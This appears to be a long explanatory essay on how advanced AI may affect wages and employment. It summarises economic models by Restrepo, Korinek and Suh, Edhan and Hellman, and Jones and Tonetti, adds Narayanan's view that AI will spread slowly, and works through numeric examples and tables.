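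On 30 November, Anthropic said it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised not to use any new frontier model for research on making AI more capable until 14 days after training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable" but asks for speed limits in law and suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days.

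A fourteen-day wait slows progress very little. If AI help roughly doubles the pace of research, as METR found, researchers would lose about one week of progress in two weeks without it. The real loss is smaller because they can keep using the previous model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability. The waits would then add up to 84 days. He compares the plan to driving near a cliff in fog and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

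It is also hard to know how much Anthropic slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that Anthropic released new models in September and November while calling for restraint. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued during the delay, and that Amodei acknowledged they would make up for some of the lost time.

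A delay in releasing models may matter more to workers than a delay in research. Elon Musk expected research to continue while companies kept some new capabilities from the public, Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. An insurance company can't replace its claims staff with a model that hasn't been released. But it can still use the models already on sale, and a developer can use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

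None of these measures removes a threshold. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would only move Clark's date for self-improving AI from 2028 to 2029 or 2030. OpenAI has proposed limiting how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and raising the limit as safety techniques improve. That could last longer, and the company says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. But the limit concerns how far machines may surpass people, so a system that stayed within it could still be better and cheaper than any human translator.

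## The case that people stay employed but are no longer needed

If progress doesn't stall, machines may one day be able to do everything people are paid to do. Chace concludes that nobody would then have a reason to employ a person. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes machines with much the same abilities but expects people to keep working. He thinks they would earn more than they would have in a world without computers, even though output would hardly fall if they all stopped working.

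Restrepo wrote the chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on transformative AI. He has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

### Work that either people or machines can do

Restrepo splits the economy into a long list of kinds of work. For each kind, the total amount of work is

X = L + Q/α

Here L is the amount of human labour, Q is the compute used for the work, and α is the compute needed to match one unit of human labour. If α is 4, then 20 units of compute match five units of human labour. If nobody knows how to make a machine do the work, α is infinite and only human labour contributes.

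He defines AGI as the knowledge that makes every α finite. This definition assumes that machines cross the ability threshold but leaves open whether they cross the cost threshold. For physical work, he treats compute and energy as one bundle that also runs robots. He accounts for the "human touch" by making α larger. He doubts that a patient who prefers a human therapist would insist on one if a machine matched the best therapists in the world, knew her perfectly and was available at any hour, but some patients surely would.

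*Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a formal reply to the chapter, gives athletes as a harder case. People watch sport to see other people struggle and achieve something, which more compute can't supply. The three economists don't think this undermines Restrepo's conclusion about growth. Output can grow without limit if machines do enough of the work, even if people still play the sports.

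Restrepo also assumes that compute keeps growing without limit. He cites estimates that the world's computers could together do 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980, 10¹⁸ in 2007 and about 10²¹ today. The eventual ceiling may be as high as 10⁵⁴.

### Why growth stops depending on people

Some work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and the price of that work would rise without limit if it didn't. Restrepo calls this bottleneck work, and his examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, meaning that output can keep growing without more of it and its price stays within bounds. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and possibly that of academic economists. He concedes that the boundary between the two kinds depends on what future people want.

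Restrepo proves that machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Suppose pumps are a bottleneck and only people install them. The number of installers is limited, but growing compute keeps expanding everything else, so each extra pump keeps gaining value. Eventually an extra pump is worth more than anything else the compute needed to install it could produce, and someone uses the compute to install pumps. The price of supplementary work may never rise that far, so people could remain the only ones doing it indefinitely.

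An invented economy shows what happens to output and pay. It has ten workers and only two kinds of work, translating manuals and installing pumps. Output in dollars an hour is 20 times the square root of (translation × installation), which makes both kinds of work bottlenecks. One unit of compute can match a translator. Once engineers learn how to build robots that install pumps, four units can match an installer.

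| Stage | Units of compute | Output per hour | Hourly wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No computers | 0 | $100 | $10 | 100% |
| Machines can translate | 90 | $600 | $30 | 50% |
| Machines can also install pumps | 90 | $650 | $20 | 31% |
| Compute has grown 100-fold | 9,000 | $45,200 | $20 | 0.4% |

While machines can only translate, all ten people install pumps, and output would be zero without them. Once machines can install pumps too, losing the people would reduce output from $650 an hour to $450. The economy has 90 units of compute, each adding $5 an hour, and the ten installers do work that would otherwise take another 40 units.

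Restrepo shows that the same thing happens in any economy that meets his assumptions. Even if labour and compute are multiplied together at first, as they are here, so that output needs both, they are eventually added together, along with whatever supplementary work people keep.

Without its workers, the economy would lose $200, or 31% of output, which is exactly the labour share. In Nordhaus's formula, the loss was much larger than the labour share. The labour share becomes a good measure of how much people matter only after machines can do all the bottleneck work.

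### What people would earn

An installer in the last two rows earns $20 because she saves four units of compute worth $5 each. No employer would pay her more, since a robot could do the work for $20, and competition keeps employers from paying less. Her wage stays at $20 however much compute the economy adds, because each new unit produces as much as the last. In Restrepo's general result, people who work alongside machines earn the value of the compute needed to replace them in the most compute-intensive work they can do.

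When only people do a kind of supplementary work, they earn less than it would cost to have machines do it, because otherwise it would be worth replacing them. A hotel receptionist might keep her job permanently, but only because she costs less than a machine would, and her pay would eventually stop rising.

So Chace's inference fails as long as compute is scarce, because the compute that could replace the receptionist is worth more in other uses. This is the principle of comparative advantage. But Restrepo's conclusion that people stay employed rests largely on the assumption that wages adjust until everyone has work. A minimum wage of $25 would put all ten installers out of a job, and the cost of managing and insuring people might do the same.

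If wages stop rising while output keeps growing, the labour share shrinks towards zero. Restrepo's upper limit for that share is human compute (the compute it would take to replace everybody's work) divided by human and machine compute combined.

Restrepo writes, "In the AGI world, we would not be missed." As an illustration, ten billion people at his highest estimate for the human brain, 10¹⁸ operations a second, would together perform 10²⁸ operations a second. If machine compute also reaches 10²⁸, the labour share can be at most 50%. At 10³⁰ it can be at most about 1%, and output would fall by roughly half a percent if half of all workers quit.

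These numbers aren't a forecast, because the limit applies only once machines do all the bottleneck work, and nobody knows how much compute it takes to replace a worker. A bookkeeper's job probably takes far less compute than a whole brain. Machines' 10²¹, an estimate for early 2023, is ten million times smaller than 10²⁸. Compute had grown about a thousandfold in the 16 years before that estimate. At the same pace, machines would reach 10²⁸ around 2060. If a brain does only 10¹⁶ operations a second, they would match the human total around 2050.

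Another problem, raised by Thompson and colleagues, is that Restrepo's equations leave out how people change what they buy as they grow richer. Rising incomes have shifted demand towards healthcare, education and entertainment. If richer people spent an ever larger share of their income on work they insisted a person do, some wages could keep rising with output after all.

### Better off than when?

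Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Suppose 1% of the workforce, with a typical mix of skills, moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people did before. They would produce 1% of the old output there, because he assumes that output scales in proportion to its inputs. The rest of the economy would lose what they had been adding to it, which equals their wages. In a competitive market, people and compute are already used where they produce the most, so the move can't raise total output. The wages they gave up must therefore be at least 1% of the old output.

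This works only if people need nothing in the zone except their own labour. If they also needed land or energy, they would have to outbid the machines' owners for it. Restrepo accepts this, but he expects AGI to help expand the supply of such resources. He adds that the combined income from wages and these resources would still rise, though a worker who owns none of the resources would receive only the wages.

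His comparison is also with an economy that has no compute at all. In the example, the installers earn $20 with AGI and $10 without computers, as the proof requires. But they earned $30 when machines could only translate, and they wouldn't earn that much again in a no-AGI zone. They would have to rent the 90 units of compute that did their translating, and the price has risen from $3.33 to $5 a unit because compute can now also install pumps. Rent would take $450 of their $600, leaving them $15 each.

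Workers today are much closer to that middle stage than to a world without computers. Thompson and colleagues say it is unclear whether moving from partial to full automation would benefit workers. They cite Autor and Thompson, who found that wages have tended to fall when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. They also question whether people would still receive the full value of their work if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power. Restrepo suggests sharing the income from compute through a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource, but nothing in his model would make the owners agree to either.

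### Smooth and jagged transitions

Pay can reach its final level in very different ways. Suppose engineers already know how to build robots that install pumps, but compute is scarce. As compute grows from 10 units to 40, the installers' wage rises from $10 to $20. At 40 units the robots start to pay for themselves, and the wage stays at $20 from then on, so nobody's pay ever falls.

Restrepo finds that total wages rise steadily when compute is the limiting factor. A particular group's pay may fall for a while as machines take over its easier tasks, but workers gradually move to harder ones.

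If the limit is know-how, the transition is jagged, because compute piles up while people still install every pump. With 90 units of compute the wage reaches $30, and with 1,000 it would reach $100. When the robots work, the wage drops to $20 at once. The longer the engineers take, the more installers earn in the meantime and the further their pay falls afterwards. Restrepo finds that a group's pay always drops in this way when machines learn the last task the group can do, but total wages can jump up or down.

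High pay for manual work would therefore not guarantee that it will last. The wage gains of electricians and carers in the extreme Anthropic scenario could precede a jagged drop.

Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two paths. Some tasks need far more compute than others, and algorithms improve at different rates in different fields.

### Wages that fall before machines can do everything

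*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds that wages can collapse while there are still tasks that only people can do. In its model, tasks are complements that differ in how much computation they take, and machines learn the ones that take the least first.

As machines take over tasks, workers crowd into the ones that are left, while the existing capital has to cover more tasks. Eventually labour is no longer scarcer than capital, and an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra unit of capital. With ten units of capital per worker, this happens when machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, or 91%. In one of Korinek and Suh's calculations, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before they can do 91%.

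Saving can prevent this because it adds capital, which makes labour scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. They take their two dates for AGI from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that it might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Tasks only people can do | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Grows about 2% a year | Keep rising |
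| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Shrink fast, then slowly, and never run out | Keeps growing | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

Wages in the two AGI scenarios end up at a little over a third of their initial level, given the model's formulas and starting values.

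Slower automation would help workers. Under Korinek and Suh's assumptions, wages grow fastest in the long run if machines take over about 9% of the remaining tasks each year. At 18%, wages stop growing, and above that they collapse. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) notes that wages can collapse even if machines never learn to do every task.

A government could hold automation back, for instance by reserving the jobs of judges and priests for people. Korinek and Suh work out what would happen if it did so from year 14 of the baseline AGI scenario. Wages would keep growing exponentially, but the country would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had.

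Even the business-as-usual scenario holds only if no other resource is scarce. If a fixed resource such as minerals receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years. By year 25 labour is no longer scarcer than capital, although some tasks still require people.

A collapse in wages is consistent with Restrepo's proof, because Korinek and Suh also find that, for a given amount of capital, the wage is the same when machines can do everything as when they can do nothing. The collapse is a fall from the high wages in between, like the $30 in the example. In Restrepo's model, workers can end up earning more than they would without machines because they specialise in whatever machines do least efficiently. Korinek and Suh rule out this gain by assuming that a unit of capital does every automated task exactly as well as a worker.

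### Where the machines come from

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. When AI also does science, extra compute raises output both directly and by improving technology. If compute grows at a rate g, output grows at g(1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 2 and compute grows 20% a year, technology improves by 10% a year and output grows by 30%. That is about as fast as Davidson's explosive growth, but the rate stays constant. A singularity would require compute itself to grow explosively, which Restrepo's assumption excludes.

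Korinek and Suh do get a singularity, because they let people invest part of output in more machines, which speed up research and so raise output again. With the same β and machines doing half of all research tasks, output becomes infinite in finite time once machines can do more than three quarters of production tasks, and wages soar too. But this result assumes that tasks are easier to substitute for one another than in their main scenarios, and an economy in which every task stays essential would behave differently. Korinek and Suh also think fixed resources would eventually hold growth back.

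Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will keep growing as it has. Annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. The chips that run AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If chips and algorithms both stopped improving, more compute would require proportionally more spending, and some automation that is technically possible might never be worth the money. They cite an analysis of computer-vision tasks, which estimated that employing people would still make financial sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. In the example, if compute stopped growing at 90 units, people would keep their 31% of income.

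The machines also have to be paid for, and Edhan and Hellman (2026) point out in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* that some of the money may have to come from workers' savings, which can shrink as machines replace workers. They use the term "breakaway" for the point at which the owners of capital and AI save enough on their own to keep automation going.

Suppose an economy produces $1,000, the owners save 30% of their income, and further automation needs $150 of investment. If the owners receive 40% of all income, they save $120 and still need workers' savings. If automation raises their share to 60%, they save $180 and can fund the investment alone. Even if output then fell to $900, they would save $162, which is still enough. Owners can therefore fund further automation from their own savings even if it makes the economy as a whole poorer. They can also reach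 this point, called breakaway, while production still needs people.

In Edhan and Hellman's model, adding AI workers can raise or lower total labour income, depending on how easily AI substitutes for people. If physical capital receives a third of income, more AI raises labour income as long as the elasticity of substitution between AI and people is below three.

They treat a job as a bundle of core tasks and assume that it needs a person until machines can do every one of them. When machines can do 90% of all tasks, a job with ten core tasks has a 65% chance of still needing a person. When they can do 99%, the chance is just under 10%. Near full automation, total labour income can fall in step with the number of jobs, so income per remaining job holds steady or even rises.

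Workers can be worse off even if income per job holds steady. If total labour income shrinks to nothing while just as many people want work, the hourly wage falls to zero. Income per job holds steady only because each remaining job takes more and more labour.

In the example, an installer still earns at least $20 once machines can install pumps, because she can work alongside the robots and charge what they cost. Workers in Edhan and Hellman's model can't do this, since human labour counts only in tasks that machines haven't taken over. Whether wages have a floor therefore depends partly on whether employers could still use a person after reorganising the work around machines.

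## The case that the hardest tasks keep human work scarce

In Restrepo's model, people stop mattering to output once machines do all the work on which growth depends. Charles I. Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti focus more on how long that would take. They think a shrinking set of weak-link tasks could hold the economy back for decades, and that people would stay valuable for as long as those tasks require them. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses American data since 1950 to estimate how strong this effect is. The paper is a draft, and Jones and Tonetti warn in the March version that the numbers may change.

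Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts how much the idea of weak links owes to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A better engine would not have saved the shuttle. Jones (2025) also credits William Baumol, who argued that growth depends less on what we do well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

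### How a task passes from people to machines

In the model, output comes from many tasks, which combine as follows:

Y = Z × (Σ αᵢYᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i, αᵢ is the weight of that task, and Z represents improvements that help everything equally. Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Any value below one makes every task essential.

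The formula is easiest to follow when σ is 0.5 and Z is 1, because it then reduces to

1/Y = Σ αᵢ/Yᵢ

Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, making pumps and installing them. When it does 10 units of each, output is 10. If factories make 100 units while installers still manage 10, output rises to about 18. If factories make an unlimited number of pumps, output rises to 20.

As in the model of Farboodi and colleagues, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task:

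Yᵢ = mᵢKᵢ + hᵢLᵢ

Here K is capital, L is labour, and mᵢ and hᵢ are the amounts of task i that one unit of capital and one unit of labour can do. A firm uses machines for a task when they do at least as much of it per dollar as workers do, which means mᵢ/r ≥ hᵢ/w, where r is the cost of a unit of capital and w is the wage.

If a worker packs 10 pumps an hour for $20 and a machine packs 100 an hour for $200, packing costs $2 a pump either way, so the firm gains nothing on the day it switches. Jones and Tonetti prove that, if automation is gradual, switching from workers to machines does not in itself add to productivity growth in the whole economy.

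Automation pays off later, because it moves work from an input that hardly improves to one that improves quickly. If the worker becomes 0.5% more productive each year, the machine becomes 4.1% more productive and their hourly costs stay the same, then after 20 years packing a pump costs about 90 cents with the machine and $1.81 with the worker.

### What automation did for past growth

The same logic gives a way to break down past growth in productivity, meaning output per combined unit of labour and capital:

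productivity growth = growth common to all tasks + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

Productivity in US private business grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, and an average of 35% of income went to capital. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the first term was at most −0.1% a year and that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each did. In farming and the four other industries they examined, the gap was at least 3 points.

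The small improvement in people over 73 years is less surprising than it may seem, because the official statistics already subtract the effect of better education and the comparison is task by task. Jones and Tonetti suspect that a graduate today would not be much better at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer than a graduate in 1950.

They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken on no new tasks after 1950. At least 87% of private-business productivity growth would have disappeared. Machines would have become superb at about a third of the economy's tasks, but so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of the actual 42%. Because the growth formula multiplies the machines' advantage by capital's share, that advantage would by then have added almost nothing to growth.

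Computers have already followed this pattern to some extent. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of private-business income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%. Prices fell faster than use grew, as we would expect with an elasticity below one. The figures come from a December 2024 data release, so we can't learn much from them about recent spending on AI.

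The weakest part of the accounting is the measure of automation, which Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". No statistical office records what share of tasks machines do, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports. For each sector, they had it list at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and estimate how far machines had taken over each one at roughly ten-year intervals. The average for private business rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which implies that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

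Experience with such tools gives reason to doubt the model's estimate of how automated windshield installation was in 1957. In March, Jones and Tonetti still planned to refine the instructions and repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers varied. The printed instructions for car manufacturing refer to "the fraction of farms" that had automated each task, presumably a leftover from the agricultural version.

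The result depends heavily on these answers. To get the −0.1%, Jones and Tonetti start with 2.3%, roughly the growth of output per unit of labour, and subtract the 1.7% automation rate divided by 0.7 (one minus the elasticity). If the true automation rate was half as high, the −0.1% becomes 1.1%, and the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, so the data would no longer show that machines improved faster. The choice of elasticity matters less. At 0.1 instead of 0.3, freezing automation would still have reduced productivity growth by at least 57%.

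The estimates have also changed between drafts. In January, Jones and Tonetti put the gap at 5 points or more. In a February talk they credited automation with around half of past growth, according to Balsinde, in *Past Automation and Future AI*. The 87% figure is much less certain than the direction of the result, which is believable because few people would expect the machines of 1950, however much they were improved, to run today's economy.

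### When tasks become free

To see why weak links matter for AI, suppose some tasks that now earn a share s of national income became free and unlimited overnight, while the amount of everything else stayed the same. Output would be multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is one and the formula is simply 1/(1−s). The table applies it to other elasticities too.

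| Income share of the tasks that become free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (cognitive labour) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Unlimited free software would therefore make the country only about 2% richer if the elasticity is 0.5. The gain is small because hospitals and building sites would still lack the other things they need.

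The same formula makes output grow explosively as the free share of the economy nears 100%. In the 0.5 column, output rises 50-fold when 98% of the economy is free, 100-fold at 99%, and 200-fold at 99.5%. Even at 99%, output would still be zero without the people who do the last 1% of the work, as with the last pilot in Nordhaus's example.

The table also shows how much depends on σ, an elasticity that nobody has measured directly. Economists have mostly estimated how easily capital as a whole replaces labour. One review of that research puts the figure at 0.3, and other estimates run from about 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits for σ because they also reflect firms' freedom to automate more tasks. According to Conversable Economist, Jones's published essay assumes that cognitive labour is half of all inputs and finds that replacing all of it would raise GDP by 19%.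 This matches the table at an elasticity of 0.2. At 0.5, the same change would double GDP.

Assuming that everything else stayed the same is demanding, since it leaves the replaced workers idle. If cognitive labour earns a third of income and the elasticity is 0.3, output rises by 19% when the former office workers do nothing. If all of them could move into the remaining work and be as productive there as the inputs already in use, that work could expand by up to half, and output could rise by nearly 80%. The actual gain would lie between these figures, depending on how many office workers can learn jobs such as wiring buildings. Extra capital would raise output further.

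### Two simulated futures

The formula covers a single overnight change. To simulate growth over time, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model. Part of each year's output funds new ideas, which improve machines much more than people. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, and the extra output funds more ideas. Jones and Tonetti call this feedback a flywheel.

They run the model in two ways. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines start with their usual advantage of 3.6 points a year. Annual growth in income per person rises slowly, from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, income per person is only 13% higher than it would be with steady 2% growth.

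In the second simulation, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nearly reaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is a sign that the equations no longer describe a real economy. The simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the real rate, so its growth was already too high when Jones and Tonetti published it.

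They explain the difference between the two simulations with a measure of feedback, Φ. When total output rises by 1% and part of the increase pays for research, the resulting ideas and automation eventually raise output per person by Φ%. Growth explodes if Φ is above one, because each round of improvement is larger than the last, and settles down if Φ is below one, because each round is smaller. Φ is about 2.06 in the computer simulation and 0.95 in the historical one.

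Because 0.95 is so close to one, growth even in the "historical" economy eventually approaches 19% a year, though this takes a very long time. A slightly higher Φ would make growth explode, and a slightly lower one would greatly reduce the long-run rate, so we can learn little from the far end of this simulation. The slow start is more reliable, at least as a description of what happens if AI resembles earlier automation.

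Workers' share of income depends on whether machines ever take over the last tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate three endings:

- If machines eventually do everything, labour's share falls to zero and growth explodes.
- If people always do some fixed set of tasks, labour's share rises towards 100%, but growth slows to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.
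- If the set of human tasks keeps shrinking but never quite disappears, labour keeps a little over 60% of income.

In the historical simulation, economic growth is nearly identical in all three cases for about 75 years. We therefore could not tell from slow growth or a stable labour share in the 2030s which ending to expect.

Jones (2026) presents the argument without most of the equations in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He thinks it "distinctly possible" that AI will speed up growth, but expects large gains only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. A computer can invert a matrix quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He adds that harm may come sooner than the benefits, because someone who wants to cause harm needs to break only one link.

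In slides for a talk with the same title, Jones applies the idea to individual jobs. There are more radiologists now than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their work. Jones argues that automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise pay because the worker spends more time on the part that is still scarce, whereas an Uber driver's pay would fall because a self-driving car does the whole job. This depends on demand. If radiologists could handle four times as many patients and hospitals had no more patients to send them, most would lose their jobs.

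### Whether AGI would remove the weak links together

Critics mostly accept the arithmetic but object to the speed. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, and cites 13% as the fastest growth Jones considers, a figure from a later version of the computer simulation. The blogger thinks AI became general enough for learning in one task to carry over to others only about a decade ago, which is too recent to have much effect on data that end between 2017 and 2023. A technology that can learn new tasks in general wouldn't have to take them over one by one.

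Jones and Tonetti think people will still do some kinds of work for at least several decades, such as helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than humans at any of these tasks that economic growth requires, and that robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person around the same time.

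To take over nine tenths of the remaining human tasks in four years, machines would have to take over about 44% of what was left each year. The past rate was 1.7%, and even in the computer industry it was only about 4%. A robot that can rewire a house could still cost more than an electrician. But these past rates come from a period without AGI, so they can't rule out a rate of 44% if it arrives.

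Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI, and that an economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. All ideas go into a single stock, so the model can't represent AI research that improves AI in particular. It also spreads the benefit of ideas across tasks in a fixed pattern, although companies would have a strong incentive to aim their research at the bottlenecks, where a breakthrough is worth the most.

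Other models support Coey on this point. Farboodi and colleagues find that when tasks are complements, capital flows towards the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps advancing. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which a growth singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

Coey also doubts that AI would leave research unchanged. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas get harder to find, so that when the stock of ideas doubles, the same research effort produces only a quarter as many new ones. If AI helped scientists enough to raise that to half as many, Φ in the historical simulation would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode in that simulation too. Coey acknowledges having only anecdotal evidence that AI is doing this.

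One of his suggestions, that AI could make people better at the tasks they keep, is better news for workers. A nurse, for example, might use AI to look after more patients well. The model leaves this out, since either a person or a machine does each task and better machines never improve people's work. Jones and Tonetti chose their 0.5% for human improvement by "introspection", so the true figure could be higher. If AI made people much better at the hardest tasks, growth could speed up while still depending on human work.

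Companies might also reorganise production so that they no longer need a difficult task. A pump maker that can't find installers could design a pump that customers plug in themselves, rather than wait for a robot that can do an installer's job. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways to do old tasks, such as farmers' move from tilling by hand to an ox and plough and then to a GPS-guided tractor. In their equations, the new pump would count as a leap in machines' productivity at installation. But in their simulations, machines take over tasks gradually and in a fixed order, so no such leaps occur.

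Jones and Tonetti describe the two simulations as extremes and expect the future to be a mix of both. In the faster one, the explosion takes about 40 years even though machines everywhere improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry, which partly answers the critics. Jones also points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held its 2005 race for them. But both simulations use rates of improvement from before AGI, so they won't persuade anyone who expects machines to become good at nearly everything within a few years.

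Even if weak links slow growth, human work may not be one of them. Conversable Economist mentions land and natural resources, which AI can't create more of. Bayesian Investor also expects limits after 2030, but mostly from things like energy. An economy short of electricity could grow slowly without needing people, and the owners of power stations would collect the income from that scarcity.

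## The case that AI spreads like earlier technologies and people move to new work

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects most uses of AI to spread about as slowly as self-driving cars have. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, he says AI will transform the economy, but "over a period of decades". He and his co-author Sayash Kapoor call this view "AI as normal technology", though they consider AI a major invention and compare it to the Industrial Revolution.

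Slow spread alone wouldn't keep people useful, because a technology could take 40 years to spread and still replace everyone. People also need new work to move into. A 2026 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sorts participants in the debate by what they expect on both points. It places Narayanan and the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu among "the patient", and David Autor, also at MIT, among "the excited" with an asterisk.

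### From a discovery to reorganised work

Narayanan divides the spread of a technology into four stages. Researchers first discover the principles, as physicists did with electromagnetism. Companies then turn the principles into products, people begin to use the products, and finally organisations change how they work to suit the technology.

Factories took about 40 years to reorganize around electricity. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners had to place the machines near the shafts. Replacing the engine with an electric motor saved little. The big gains came once each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, which often required a new building and workers with different training.

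Narayanan thinks this stage has barely started for AI. Acemoglu gives a more recent example of slow progress in a July essay, carried in Chinese by 虎嗅网 as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作* (2026). In 1997, the program Dragon NaturallySpeaking could already transcribe speech with 95% accuracy, yet consumers got little out of it for the next two decades. Acemoglu blames company takeovers, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems. But at 95% accuracy, someone also has to find about 15 wrong words on a 300-word page.

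Narayanan says that reliability is the concern people deploying AI raise most often. Suppose an AI agent scores 70% on a test. It may succeed every time at 70% of the tasks, in which case a company can hand it those tasks. Or it may fail at any task 30% of the time, unpredictably, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan's team measured how consistent agents were, and whether they coped with small changes, knew when they had failed and avoided irreversible damage. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

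He lists other obstacles, including old computer systems, professional knowledge that nobody has written down, and regulation. He says none of them will be "solved in the lab", which seems too strong. A better model would probably make fewer mistakes, and it could write the software that connects it to a hospital's records. A new company can also organise itself around AI from the start. Regulation is his best example, because a better model doesn't change the law.

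Some predictions have skipped these stages. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the interviewer Yascha Mounk recalls a now-famous Silicon Valley figure pointing at a field in 2017 and saying that robots would be building skyscrapers there in 18 months.

### The example of coding

Narayanan uses software engineering as an early test because programmers took up AI agents quickly. He splits the job into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone can be held accountable for. AI has sped up the writing and debugging, which was only about a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly, an engineer could finish 1.5 times as much work, far less than the tenfold gain assumed by people who predict that companies will need a tenth of the engineers.

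Higher productivity also needn't reduce employment if demand grows, as with Jones's radiologists. Narayanan estimates that employment in software engineering has grown roughly 10,000-fold since the days of machine code, because each new tool made more software worth writing. AI has made it easier to file lawsuits, which gives lawyers more to do. In translation, his most surprising example, machines came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, but the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable.

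That is somewhat reassuring for the translator in the earlier example, but the number of translators doesn't show what they earn, or how many now correct a machine's draft for less money. In another of his examples, cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and hired more tellers. But teller employment in the United States later fell as customers moved to online and mobile banking.

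Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, thinks coding is a poor model for the rest of the economy, and there are good reasons to agree. Coding suits trial-and-error training because a computer can test a program in seconds, whereas a hospital can't test a thousand ways of treating the same patient overnight. Programmers also work almost entirely in text, and many enjoy trying new tools.

If Gimbel is right, we shouldn't infer from rapid progress in coding that AI will soon do most other work. But the continued demand for software engineers is also weak evidence that other workers will stay in demand. A claims clerk's job may include nothing like the two thirds of an engineer's job that AI hasn't sped up, and customers may not want ten times as many claims processed.

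### Why he expects no laboratory milestone to end work

Many people in AI assume that recursive self-improvement would lead almost automatically to AGI and then to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Narayanan calls this assumption "a little bit silly". He distinguishes four kinds of progress, none of which guarantees another: self-improvement, humanlike intelligence, the ability to do economically valuable work, and superintelligence.

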